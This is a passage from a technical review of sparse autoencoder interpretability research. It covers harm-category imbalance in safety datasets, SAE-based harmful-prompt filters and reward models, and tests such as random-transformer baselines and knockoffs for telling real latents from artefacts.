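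Varied prompts could produce additional latents that reflect real differences. A thousand prompts about shoplifting contain fewer concepts than a thousand about arson, tax evasion and drug trafficking, so the second set should produce more latents. But AART also varies the format of its texts, so some of the additional latents might respond to advertisements or encyclopedia articles instead of crimes.

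Broadening a label changes only how many prompts and latents are counted under it. If crime made up 46.9% of the prompts and were split into five equal categories, such as fraud, drugs, violence, trafficking and environmental crime, each would have 9.4%. With six prompts per latent, each new category would be linked to about 60 latents by chance. That is fewer than hate speech has, so crime would no longer dominate.

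The study's category boundaries were fairly arbitrary. GPT-4.1 put "climate change", "gambling" and "alcohol abuse" under crime, but left "landfills", "horse racing" and "smoking" uncategorized. It put "credit card fraud" under crime and "identity theft" under privacy. Aswal and Hudelot could measure the effect of these choices by regrouping the labels and recounting, without training another SAE. Separating the effect of the number of prompts from that of their variety would require retraining on balanced sets, which they did not do.

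### A shared opening phrase and no harmless text

All the prompts in the study began with the same phrase. Aswal and Hudelot show a junk latent that fired most strongly on one word of this phrase in all its top passages. They do not say how many other latents did the same, but 72% of the active latents were junk.

A latent for such a common phrase helps an SAE a lot, as do latents for other common word sequences. If the phrase made up 7% of the training tokens, a few latents could reconstruct that 7% almost perfectly.

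An opening phrase can also affect latents that fire later in the prompt. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed 1,000 prompts from 12 content categories in several ways and recorded which latents shifted consistently. In all 27 published SAEs they tested, which covered eight language models, adding context or a wrapper around a request caused larger consistent shifts than small edits to its words or punctuation. They also trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts from latent strengths in two models. The latents that shifted consistently had about twice as much effect on the classifiers' scores as those with the largest weights. A latent that Aswal and Hudelot found with their opening phrase in place might therefore behave differently on the same request without it.

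The search text also contained no harmless prompts, so every latent's strongest examples came from harmful requests. Any latent that survived the junk filter would therefore be linked to some harm, even one that responded to the word "market" in any context. This seems to have been a real problem. A rule that blocked a prompt if any of the 134 latents fired unusually strongly blocked 92.8% of harmful prompts, but also 91.2% of safe ones. The rule barely separated the two groups, although with so many latents, even good ones could cause some false alarms.

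### Imbalance in other safety datasets

Fraud is also over-represented in other safety datasets. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted the prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Disproportionately many were about system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, and too few were about self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy. After the researchers removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had too few left for a balanced set, so they wrote new ones. Their set has 10 prompts in each category, 440 in total.

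HEx-PHI, another balanced set, has 30 prompts in each of 11 categories, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). Large collections are not necessarily balanced. Aswal and Hudelot drew their harmful test prompts from BeaverTails, which has about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs and 14 harm categories. A random sample of 250 prompts reproduces any imbalance in the collection, and would contain on average only two or three prompts from a category that makes up 1% of the total.

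Whether a dataset is balanced also depends on how finely its harms are categorized. Do-Not-Answer has a similar number of questions for each of its 61 harms, about 15 on average, but its largest risk area has more than twice as many questions as its smallest because the areas cover different numbers of harms. Merging the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench into a few broad groups could create a similar imbalance.

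The right mix of harms in a test set depends on what researchers want to measure. To estimate how many harmful requests a filter will block in use, they need the same mix of harms as in real requests, but finding out which harms the filter misses requires enough examples of each harm, including rare ones.

The choice of subjects also affects published collections of latents. *Safe-SAIL* (2025) describes 1,758 safety-related latents in four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror. It has no separate areas for fraud or self-harm, but this reflects the choice of areas and is not evidence that the model represents these harms less richly.

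### SAEs for reward models

SAEs can also reveal which harms influence a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie et al., 2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. It then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the reward model's activations, first on 100 million tokens of general web text and then on the safety data. Unlike the SAE in *LLMSymGuard*, this one was trained on plenty of ordinary text before it was trained on requests about harm.

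To find safety-related latents, the team added up each latent's strength over all preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), using the last token of each sentence. They then computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all latents. GPT-4o rated how relevant the latents with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety, and the team kept 32 that received the top rating. Examples include latents for data privacy, harmful stereotypes, insults, cybercrime and refusals to give illegal advice.

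The constant $C$ keeps latents that rarely fire from getting extreme scores by chance, but it also puts rare harms at a disadvantage. Suppose $C$ is 100 and two latents each fire three times as strongly in total on preferred responses as on rejected ones. The latent for a common harm has totals of 300 and 100, so its score is 200/500 = 0.4. The latent for a rare harm has totals of 3 and 1, so its score is 2/104, or about 0.02. The latent for the rare harm might never reach GPT-4o, even though it distinguishes the responses equally well.

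A smaller constant would reduce this effect. With $C = 10$, the scores in the example would be 0.49 and 0.14. Shi and colleagues tried values ten times smaller and ten times larger than their default, with mixed effects on the reward model's overall safety score. That score combines different harms, so we can't tell from it whether latents for rare harms entered or left the selection.

The team also tested whether the second stage of SAE training mattered. They used the selected latents to find the pairs that contributed most to safety, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the top 0.5% of pairs, and trained a new reward model. Its safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1 when they used the SAE with safety training, but only to 91.1 with the SAE trained on web text alone. When they swapped 5% of pairs, the scores were much closer, at 71.8 and 73.8 respectively. This suggests that safety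 data helped the SAE identify the most influential pairs. But the experiment removed all the safety data, so it does not show how the mix of harms within that data affected the latents.

### Gaps in a safety filter

A filter built on latents can work well on common harms and fail on rare ones without any sign of a problem. If no latent activates on a harmful prompt, the filter lets the prompt through as it would a harmless one.

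An overall success rate can conceal such a gap. In this invented example, the test set contains 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Harm | Prompts | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 700 | 595 | 85% |
| Hate speech | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Self-harm | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The filter blocks 80% of the prompts overall but only 10% of those about self-harm. If each category had equal weight, its average block rate would be 58%. Raising the self-harm rate from 10% to 80% would increase the overall rate by only 3.5 percentage points, so a developer who optimizes the overall rate has little reason to improve the filter on self-harm prompts.

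Aswal and Hudelot's best rule blocked a prompt if at least eight of the 134 latents fired unusually strongly on the same token. The table compares this rule with the model's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3 1B, a separate safety model from Meta.

| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% |
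| Eight latents on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The rule blocked twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the safe ones. Aswal and Hudelot tested it on 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts and report the best of many settings. They do not break down the results, including the 78.8%, by type of harm, so there could be a gap like the one in the example.

A rule that blocks a prompt when at least eight harm-related latents fire can miss harms that have few latents. If an SAE has sixty latents for crime and five for self-harm, a prompt about self-harm will be blocked only if at least three other latents also fire. Broader latents, such as one for distress, could raise the count to eight, but they might also fire on harmless prompts.

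The threshold for an unusually strong firing, by contrast, is easier for rarely firing latents to pass. Aswal and Hudelot set it for each latent at its average strength in the training data plus 2.5 standard deviations. For a latent that is either off or fires at strength 1, the threshold is 0.26 if it fires on 1% of tokens, but 1.2 if it fires on 20%. The rare latent therefore passes whenever it fires, while the common one never can. This can help with a harm that is rare in the training data, but only if the SAE has latents for that harm and they pass the earlier cut-off for average strength.

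Testing a filter on each harm separately exposes gaps if there are enough prompts. If a filter blocks none of the ten prompts in one category of *SORRY-Bench*, its true block rate for that harm could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With the 30 prompts per category in HEx-PHI, that upper limit would be about 10%.

Another option is to use an SAE that was not trained on safety data. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that monitors latents from public SAEs for base models as a response is written. It reportedly outperforms filters trained with labels across several models and kinds of risk. This approach keeps an unbalanced set of harmful prompts out of the SAE's training text, but developers must still decide which latents signal danger. If they choose them from examples mostly about fraud, the filter may again miss self-harm, even if the SAE has a good latent for it.

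## Whether a latent reflects the model or the text

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. Clear examples and an accurate description don't establish this, because they show which text a latent fires on, not what the model does with the latent. The interpretation depends on several assumptions about the model and the SAE, and the data can undermine each of them.

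### The assumptions behind the interpretation

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, and each activation is a sparse sum of these directions, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that if the hypothesis holds, finding the directions and their strengths is dictionary learning, which expresses data as sparse combinations of initially unknown directions. An SAE is one way to do this, but its latents match the model's directions only if four things are true.

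| Assumption | What in the data can undermine it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept as a direction | The concept is too rare in the model's own training text | There is no direction to find |
| The SAE's training text activates that direction | The text leaves the concept out | No latent for harmful requests in an SAE trained on web pages |
| The SAE's loss is lowest when a latent matches the direction | The concept always appears with another, or is too rare to earn a latent | A fraud latent that misses credit card fraud |
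| Training reaches that lowest loss | The SAE sees too few examples | A latent that appears with one seed and not with another |

Each of the four assumptions can fail when a concept is rare. An SAE's training text often resembles the model's, so a concept that is rare in one is usually rare in the other. The assumptions therefore tend to be at risk for the same concepts.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the argument shows only that the SAE finds the directions for the model's concepts. It doesn't rule out latents for other patterns. An activation also carries information straight from the input, such as the current word, and a latent for any recurring pattern can reduce the SAE's loss, whether or not the model learned that pattern.

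### Latents as a useful decomposition

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that an SAE's latents are not a unique and complete list of the model's features that cannot be broken down further. To test whether latents can be broken down, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. The latents of a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a tellurium latent might combine "chemical element" and "semiconductor". Using another technique, which they call stitching, they found that SAEs are also incomplete.

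Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs "may still be useful tools". They advise researchers either to look for the basic units by other methods or to choose the SAE size that suits their task. The same reasoning would apply to the training text. If an SAE is a tool for sorting activations, a chemist can train one on chemistry papers and a lawyer can train one on contracts, and their latents can differ without either set being wrong.

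This position avoids most of the problems in the table, but it doesn't support some conclusions that safety researchers would like to draw. A missing latent is evidence that the model lacks a concept only if the SAE's latents are a nearly complete list of the model's features.

### SAEs for transformers with random weights

One way to find out how much of an SAE comes from the text is to train it on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like most current language models, these are transformers. They look up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and then pass it through a series of layers.

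The team compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- a model with random weights but the trained embeddings;
- a control, in which they kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared.

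They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama for each version and had a language model describe and score 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. SAEs for random and trained models also had similar explained variance. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that the scores separated trained from random weights. For two of the models, training SAEs on activations from a billion tokens instead made little difference.

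In the control, the word "trainers" had a different embedding each time it appeared, so neither the model nor the SAE could recognise it. The random models gave each word a consistent embedding, which was enough for good scores even though the models had learned nothing.

### How text alone can produce sparse activations

Text is already sparse before a model reads it. Each position holds one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and most words are rare. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$ plus some noise, where $z$ is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. If a layer multiplies the input by any matrix $W$, the result is

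$$Wx = (WD)\,z + \text{noise},$$

which has the same sparse strengths along new directions. For example, take the directions (1, 0) for "chemical element" and (0, 1) for "cooking", and the random matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new directions are (0.5, 2) and (−1, 0.3). A passage about an element but not cooking still produces an activation along a single direction, and an SAE can learn a latent for that direction.

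Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so the team also passed data through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs balanced sparsity and explained variance better on the network's outputs than on its inputs, both for word vectors and for random noise with the same mean and variance. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The team did not determine which effect matters more in a random transformer.

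The SAEs also had plenty of latents to represent single words. They had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions. For the largest model, that was about 262,000 latents, or about five for every token in its vocabulary.

### Single words or learned concepts

The latents from random models were much simpler than one would expect from their scores. In the largest model before training, one latent fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or equipment for simulating patients. In a model with random weights, another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

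To measure this, the team calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of a latent's total strength falls on token $t$, the entropy of the spread is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The random models' latents also became harder to describe when they fired on many tokens, whereas some such latents in the trained model still had high scores.

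So the result does not show that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models, as Heap and colleagues say themselves. Its main lesson is that we can't tell from an average score what kind of latents produced it. An average of 0.8 could come from latents for abstract concepts or from latents for single words. Single-word latents also affect the coverage results. A search for latents that fire on "iron" and "gold" would probably succeed in an SAE for a random transformer too, so finding them in a trained model is weak evidence that it has learned chemistry.

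Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) reply more directly in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, which they updated after the random-transformer results appeared. They compare SAEs for different models by pairing latents that fire on the same tokens, then measuring how well a linear transformation aligns the two sets of directions. A score of 1 means perfect alignment. The score was 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the pairs. For 24 pairs of latents about emotions in two Pythia models, it was 0.83, compared with 0.15.

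Similarities like these could come from the text, since the models were trained on largely similar material. Lan and colleagues therefore compared SAEs for a trained Pythia 70M with SAEs for a version with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, which remove punctuation and pairs that share none of their top tokens. The team takes this as a sign that its method detects structure in the model's computation and not just in the text.

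The comparison has two weaknesses. The team says its SAEs were not very good because they were trained on only 100 million tokens. Even two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds had an average score of only 0.376 when compared layer by layer, so a low score for the random model is less striking. The test also used the smallest Pythia model, where the interpretation scores of trained and random versions differ most. A comparison on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where those scores overlap, would be more informative.

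### Frequency in the model's training text

A random transformer is an extreme case of a model that has seen too little of a concept. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how much text ordinary models need before they represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, as a direction or another linear structure. They used three models with public training data, GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, and counted how often about 10,000 names and terms appeared together in that data.

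For each relation, the team tried to predict the model's answer with a linear formula,

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where $s$ is the activation for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation from which the model produces the object, "trumpet". They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of the relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the activation for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is called causality.

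Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). It averaged more than 0.9 once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter how early in training the pairs reached the threshold.

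A model can also know facts without representing them linearly. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. This suggests that not every concept a model knows has a simple linear form that an SAE could find.

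Merullo and colleagues did not measure SAE latents, though. A formula that connects musicians to instruments is different from a direction for "trumpet", which may take more or fewer examples to learn. They also did not change the training data, so common relations may have a linear form partly because they are simpler.

With that caution, the result shows that frequency can work differently in training a model and training an SAE. The model's learning depended on the total number of appearances. The larger OLMo model was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 appearances amount to one per 2 billion tokens. For an SAE, Templeton and colleagues' rule concerns a concept's share of the text, and by that rule a concept this rare would need an SAE with about 2 billion alive latents. A model can therefore learn many things that are far too rare for any published SAE to give them a latent.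 When a latent is missing, the SAE alone can't show whether the concept was too rare in the model's training text or in the SAE's.

Companies often keep their models' training data secret, but a model gives some indication of what was common in it. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on the OLMo model's linear formulas and used it to estimate how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true number in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's output probabilities. Some estimates were far off, such as nearly a million appearances for the constellation Boötes, about 346 times the true number.

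### Training an SAE on the model's own text

If the SAE's training text differs from what the model learned, the model could write the text itself. *FaithfulSAE* prompted each model with only the beginning-of-text token and let it generate freely to collect about 100 million tokens. The researchers expected SAEs trained on this text to have fewer latents for patterns that the model had never learned.

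They first compared the model's own text with three collections of instructions, using Pythia models that had not been trained to follow instructions. For Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and between 13% and 22% when trained on the instruction collections. For Pythia 1.4B, the share was 71% with the model's own text and with two of the collections, and 61% with the third. SAEs also shared a smaller percentage of their latents when trained on text from the other Pythia model than on the model's own text.

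Web text was harder to beat. The table shows the share of latents in common between two seeds for each kind of text.

| Model | Model's own text | FineWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 42.3% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.5% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 9.4% | 10.7% |

The model's own text did better only once, beating FineWeb on GPT-2 by half a percentage point. The team suggests that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. The models' generated text was less varied in at least one respect, since the opening words of its passages included only 0.4% to 21% of each model's vocabulary.

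Generated text did better when the team trained classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions, giving the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. However, half of those wins came from CoLA, the grammar collection with many doubtful labels, and one of them had a margin of 0.0001.

The team also counted "fake features", which they define as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in random sequences. Training on the model's own text gave the lowest share of these in five of seven models, the exceptions being the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. But the share was below 1% in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on the model's own text gave about 68 fake features out of 16,384 latents, compared with 88 for the Pile and 90 for FineWeb.

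This measure may not count the right latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that latents that fire very often tend to reflect something meaningful in the model, such as a token's position or part of speech. A latent for position would also fire on random sequences, so the measure could count it as fake. The measure would miss a latent that fires only on "Stark", like the one from the random transformer, because it would almost never fire on random tokens.

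Using the model's own text also doesn't help with rare concepts. If a model imitates its training text well, a concept will appear in its output about as often as it did in that text. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 million tokens of generated text.

### The same features in base and chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning a base model into a chat model mostly changes when existing features are active, rather than which directions the model uses. If so, the concepts an SAE finds in the base model would still apply to the chat model, though they would be active at different rates.

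The team trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They tested the SAEs on chat logs, first with the base model and then with the chat model. Switching to chat logs raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The text made more difference than the model, as it did when researchers crossed models and datasets for Qwen 1.5. Neither change had much effect for the Qwen models in the new study, possibly because their base versions had already trained on many conversations.

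A simple explanation would be that the base and chat models have nearly identical activations. To rule this out, the team gave both models the same web text and kept only the tokens where their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. They then computed the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},$$

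with both errors averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the base model's SAE reconstructs the chat activation more closely than the base activation matches it. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE was capturing part of what fine-tuning had changed.

It did so with different latents. The team divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active per token, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them. A case study of how chat models refuse harmful requests also pointed to existing latents that fire in new situations.

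Changes in frequency matter for SAEs because an SAE learns a latent for a feature only if the feature is active often enough in the training text. Suppose a feature is active once per 10 million tokens when a base model processes web pages, but once per thousand tokens when the chat model responds to users. An SAE with a million latents trained on the base model would probably leave the feature out, even though the base model already has it and the chat model uses it often.

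The evidence for reuse is weaker than the evidence that base SAEs transfer well. An SAE trained on a base model can describe a chat model only in terms of the latents it has, so anything new ends up in the reconstruction error. The SAEs that the team trained on the chat models had about 9% lower errors, with only a quarter of the training data. Some of that gap could come from new features, and some from a better fit to chat text. Galichin and colleagues also cite studies that found concepts specific to fine-tuned models, such as using tools and apologising. The low overlap in active latents is also hard to interpret, because different sets of latents can reconstruct similar activations about equally well, and a modest change in the activation might switch the SAE from one set to another.

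## Tests for telling real features from artefacts

To test whether a latent reflects the model, researchers can change one thing, such as the SAE's weights, the labels or the text, and keep the rest the same. Each test rules out only some artefacts.

### Artificial data with known features

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can compare an SAE's latents with them directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 present in each sample. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the width and sparsity matched the data.

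In the more realistic version, the rarest feature appeared in about three per million samples and the most frequent in about 6% of samples. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%.

Rarity can't be the only reason for the failures, because three of the four types of SAE also failed when every feature was equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance, yet the BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features in each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

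This test is harder than the real problem in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, interference shifts the reading along any other random direction by about 0.45 ($\sqrt{20} \times 0.1$). If every present feature has strength 1, about 40 absent features will also read above 1, twice the number present. In Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 features and 160 present at once, the same calculation gives only about five such absent features. The TopK result shows that the artificial task can be solved, but a recovery rate of 7% to 9% may not apply to language models.

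The test keeps the true features fixed and varies the type of SAE. It shows that explained variance doesn't prove the latents are correct, but it can't show how many of a real SAE's latents are correct.

### Baselines with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines in which part of the SAE is random.

- In the frozen-decoder baseline, every latent's direction is a random vector that training cannot change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
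- In the soft-frozen baseline, the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After each training step, the software pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so chance determines what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

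The team trained all of these on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, with the same settings and data order. The paper's summary reports that the baselines nearly matched trained SAEs on interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretation score is how accurately a latent's description can be used to detect text that activates it. The probing score is how accurately the best single latent detects a labelled concept. For editing, the researchers change latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

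The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. Across the layers and models tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

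The soft-frozen baseline can also learn a good deal about the model's features, despite its random start. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine similarity of at most 0.31 to such a feature, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. The result at 0.95 is better evidence that editing scores don't require accurate directions.

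Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Interpretation scores depend on when latents fire, so it is less surprising that the soft-frozen latents were easy to describe. The frozen-encoder baseline is the stricter test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. This close match mostly shows that hardly any edits worked.

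These baselines keep the model and the text fixed and vary how much the SAE can learn. If an SAE clearly outperforms them, its score does not come merely from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from. The SAE may still have latents for word patterns that the model never learned, an artefact that training SAEs on random transformers can reveal. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend comparing any new design with all three baselines, over several seeds and separately on each measure.

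### Inserted words and paraphrases

Researchers often search for a concept by comparing texts that contain it with texts that don't. Latents that activate differently on the two sets may respond to the concept or just to words that accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested which was true for step-by-step reasoning, which tends to contain words such as "wait" and "therefore".

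For each SAE, one study took the 100 latents whose peak activation differed most between reasoning and other text. It then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into passages without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the latents. A language model then wrote new passages for the latents that did not respond to inserted words, and no latent passed every test. Some of these passages contained no reasoning but activated the latent, while others paraphrased real reasoning without activating it.

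Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might learn a feature for a word rather than for reasoning. Suppose that reasoning text always adds 1 along the direction for "wait", and also adds a component of the same average size that varies from passage to passage and is spread evenly over 100 other directions. Each of those directions has a typical strength of 0.1. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE minimises its loss by ignoring any strength below 0.2. It reduces "wait" from 1 to 0.8 and drops about 95% of the other strengths. If the same variation is spread over 400 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.05 and the SAE drops practically all of them. This model is deliberately simple and assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own.

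The insertion test can also be too strict. The team called a latent token-driven if any of several ways of inserting words raised its average activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations. A latent that barely activates on ordinary text can meet that threshold while still activating much less than it does on real reasoning.

The same method would suit harm categories. A researcher could insert "bomb" into a recipe for bath bombs, or rewrite a request for a weapon without the usual words, and see whether a latent labelled "weapons" responds to the words or to the request. This changes only the text, not the model or the latent, and can expose a label that is too broad. It does not show whether the model uses the latent, and a latent that detects a single word may still be a real feature.

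### Synthetic copies of latents

If none of the 32,768 latents in an SAE had anything to do with a label, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would still flag about 330 of them by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected latents.

The method first creates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every latent. The copies have the same averages and correlations as the originals, so a copy of a tellurium latent is as strongly correlated with the "chemical element" latent as the original is. The software makes the copies without looking at the labels. In the simplest case, where a latent $X$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the other latents, its copy is

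$$\tilde{X} = (1 - s)\,X + \sqrt{2s - s^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $s$ controls how far the copy departs from the original. The variance stays at 1 because $(1-s)^2 + 2s - s^2 = 1$.

The software then trains one classifier to predict the label from all the originals and copies together. Each pair gets a score,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. If a latent adds no information about the label, its copy is just as useful, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every latent with a score of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest value that satisfies

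$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores} \le -t}{\text{number of scores} \ge t} \le q,$$

and $q$ is the highest acceptable share of false discoveries.

Suppose twelve latents have scores of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, and $q$ is 0.2.

| Threshold $t$ | Scores of at least $t$ | Scores of at most $-t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
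| 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

The threshold is 0.7, and the method selects seven latents. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it can never select fewer than ten latents at $q = 0.1$, so it is a poor fit for a rare harm with only two or three latents.

Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average strength, since the method needs more sentences than latents. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 of them. He concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or accidental correlations.

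Latents that the method does not select may still be real. The method limits false discoveries among the selected latents but not the number of real ones it misses. It also tests whether a latent adds information beyond the others, so it may reject two latents that both track sentiment because either could replace the other. Choosing latents by average strength also removes those that fire rarely, as the cut-off in *LLMSymGuard* did.

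The limit on false discoveries is only approximate here because the copies don't behave just like the originals. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, so they can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, whereas a latent's strength is never negative and is usually zero. He reports an accuracy of 77.4% on the sentences used for training but no result on new ones.

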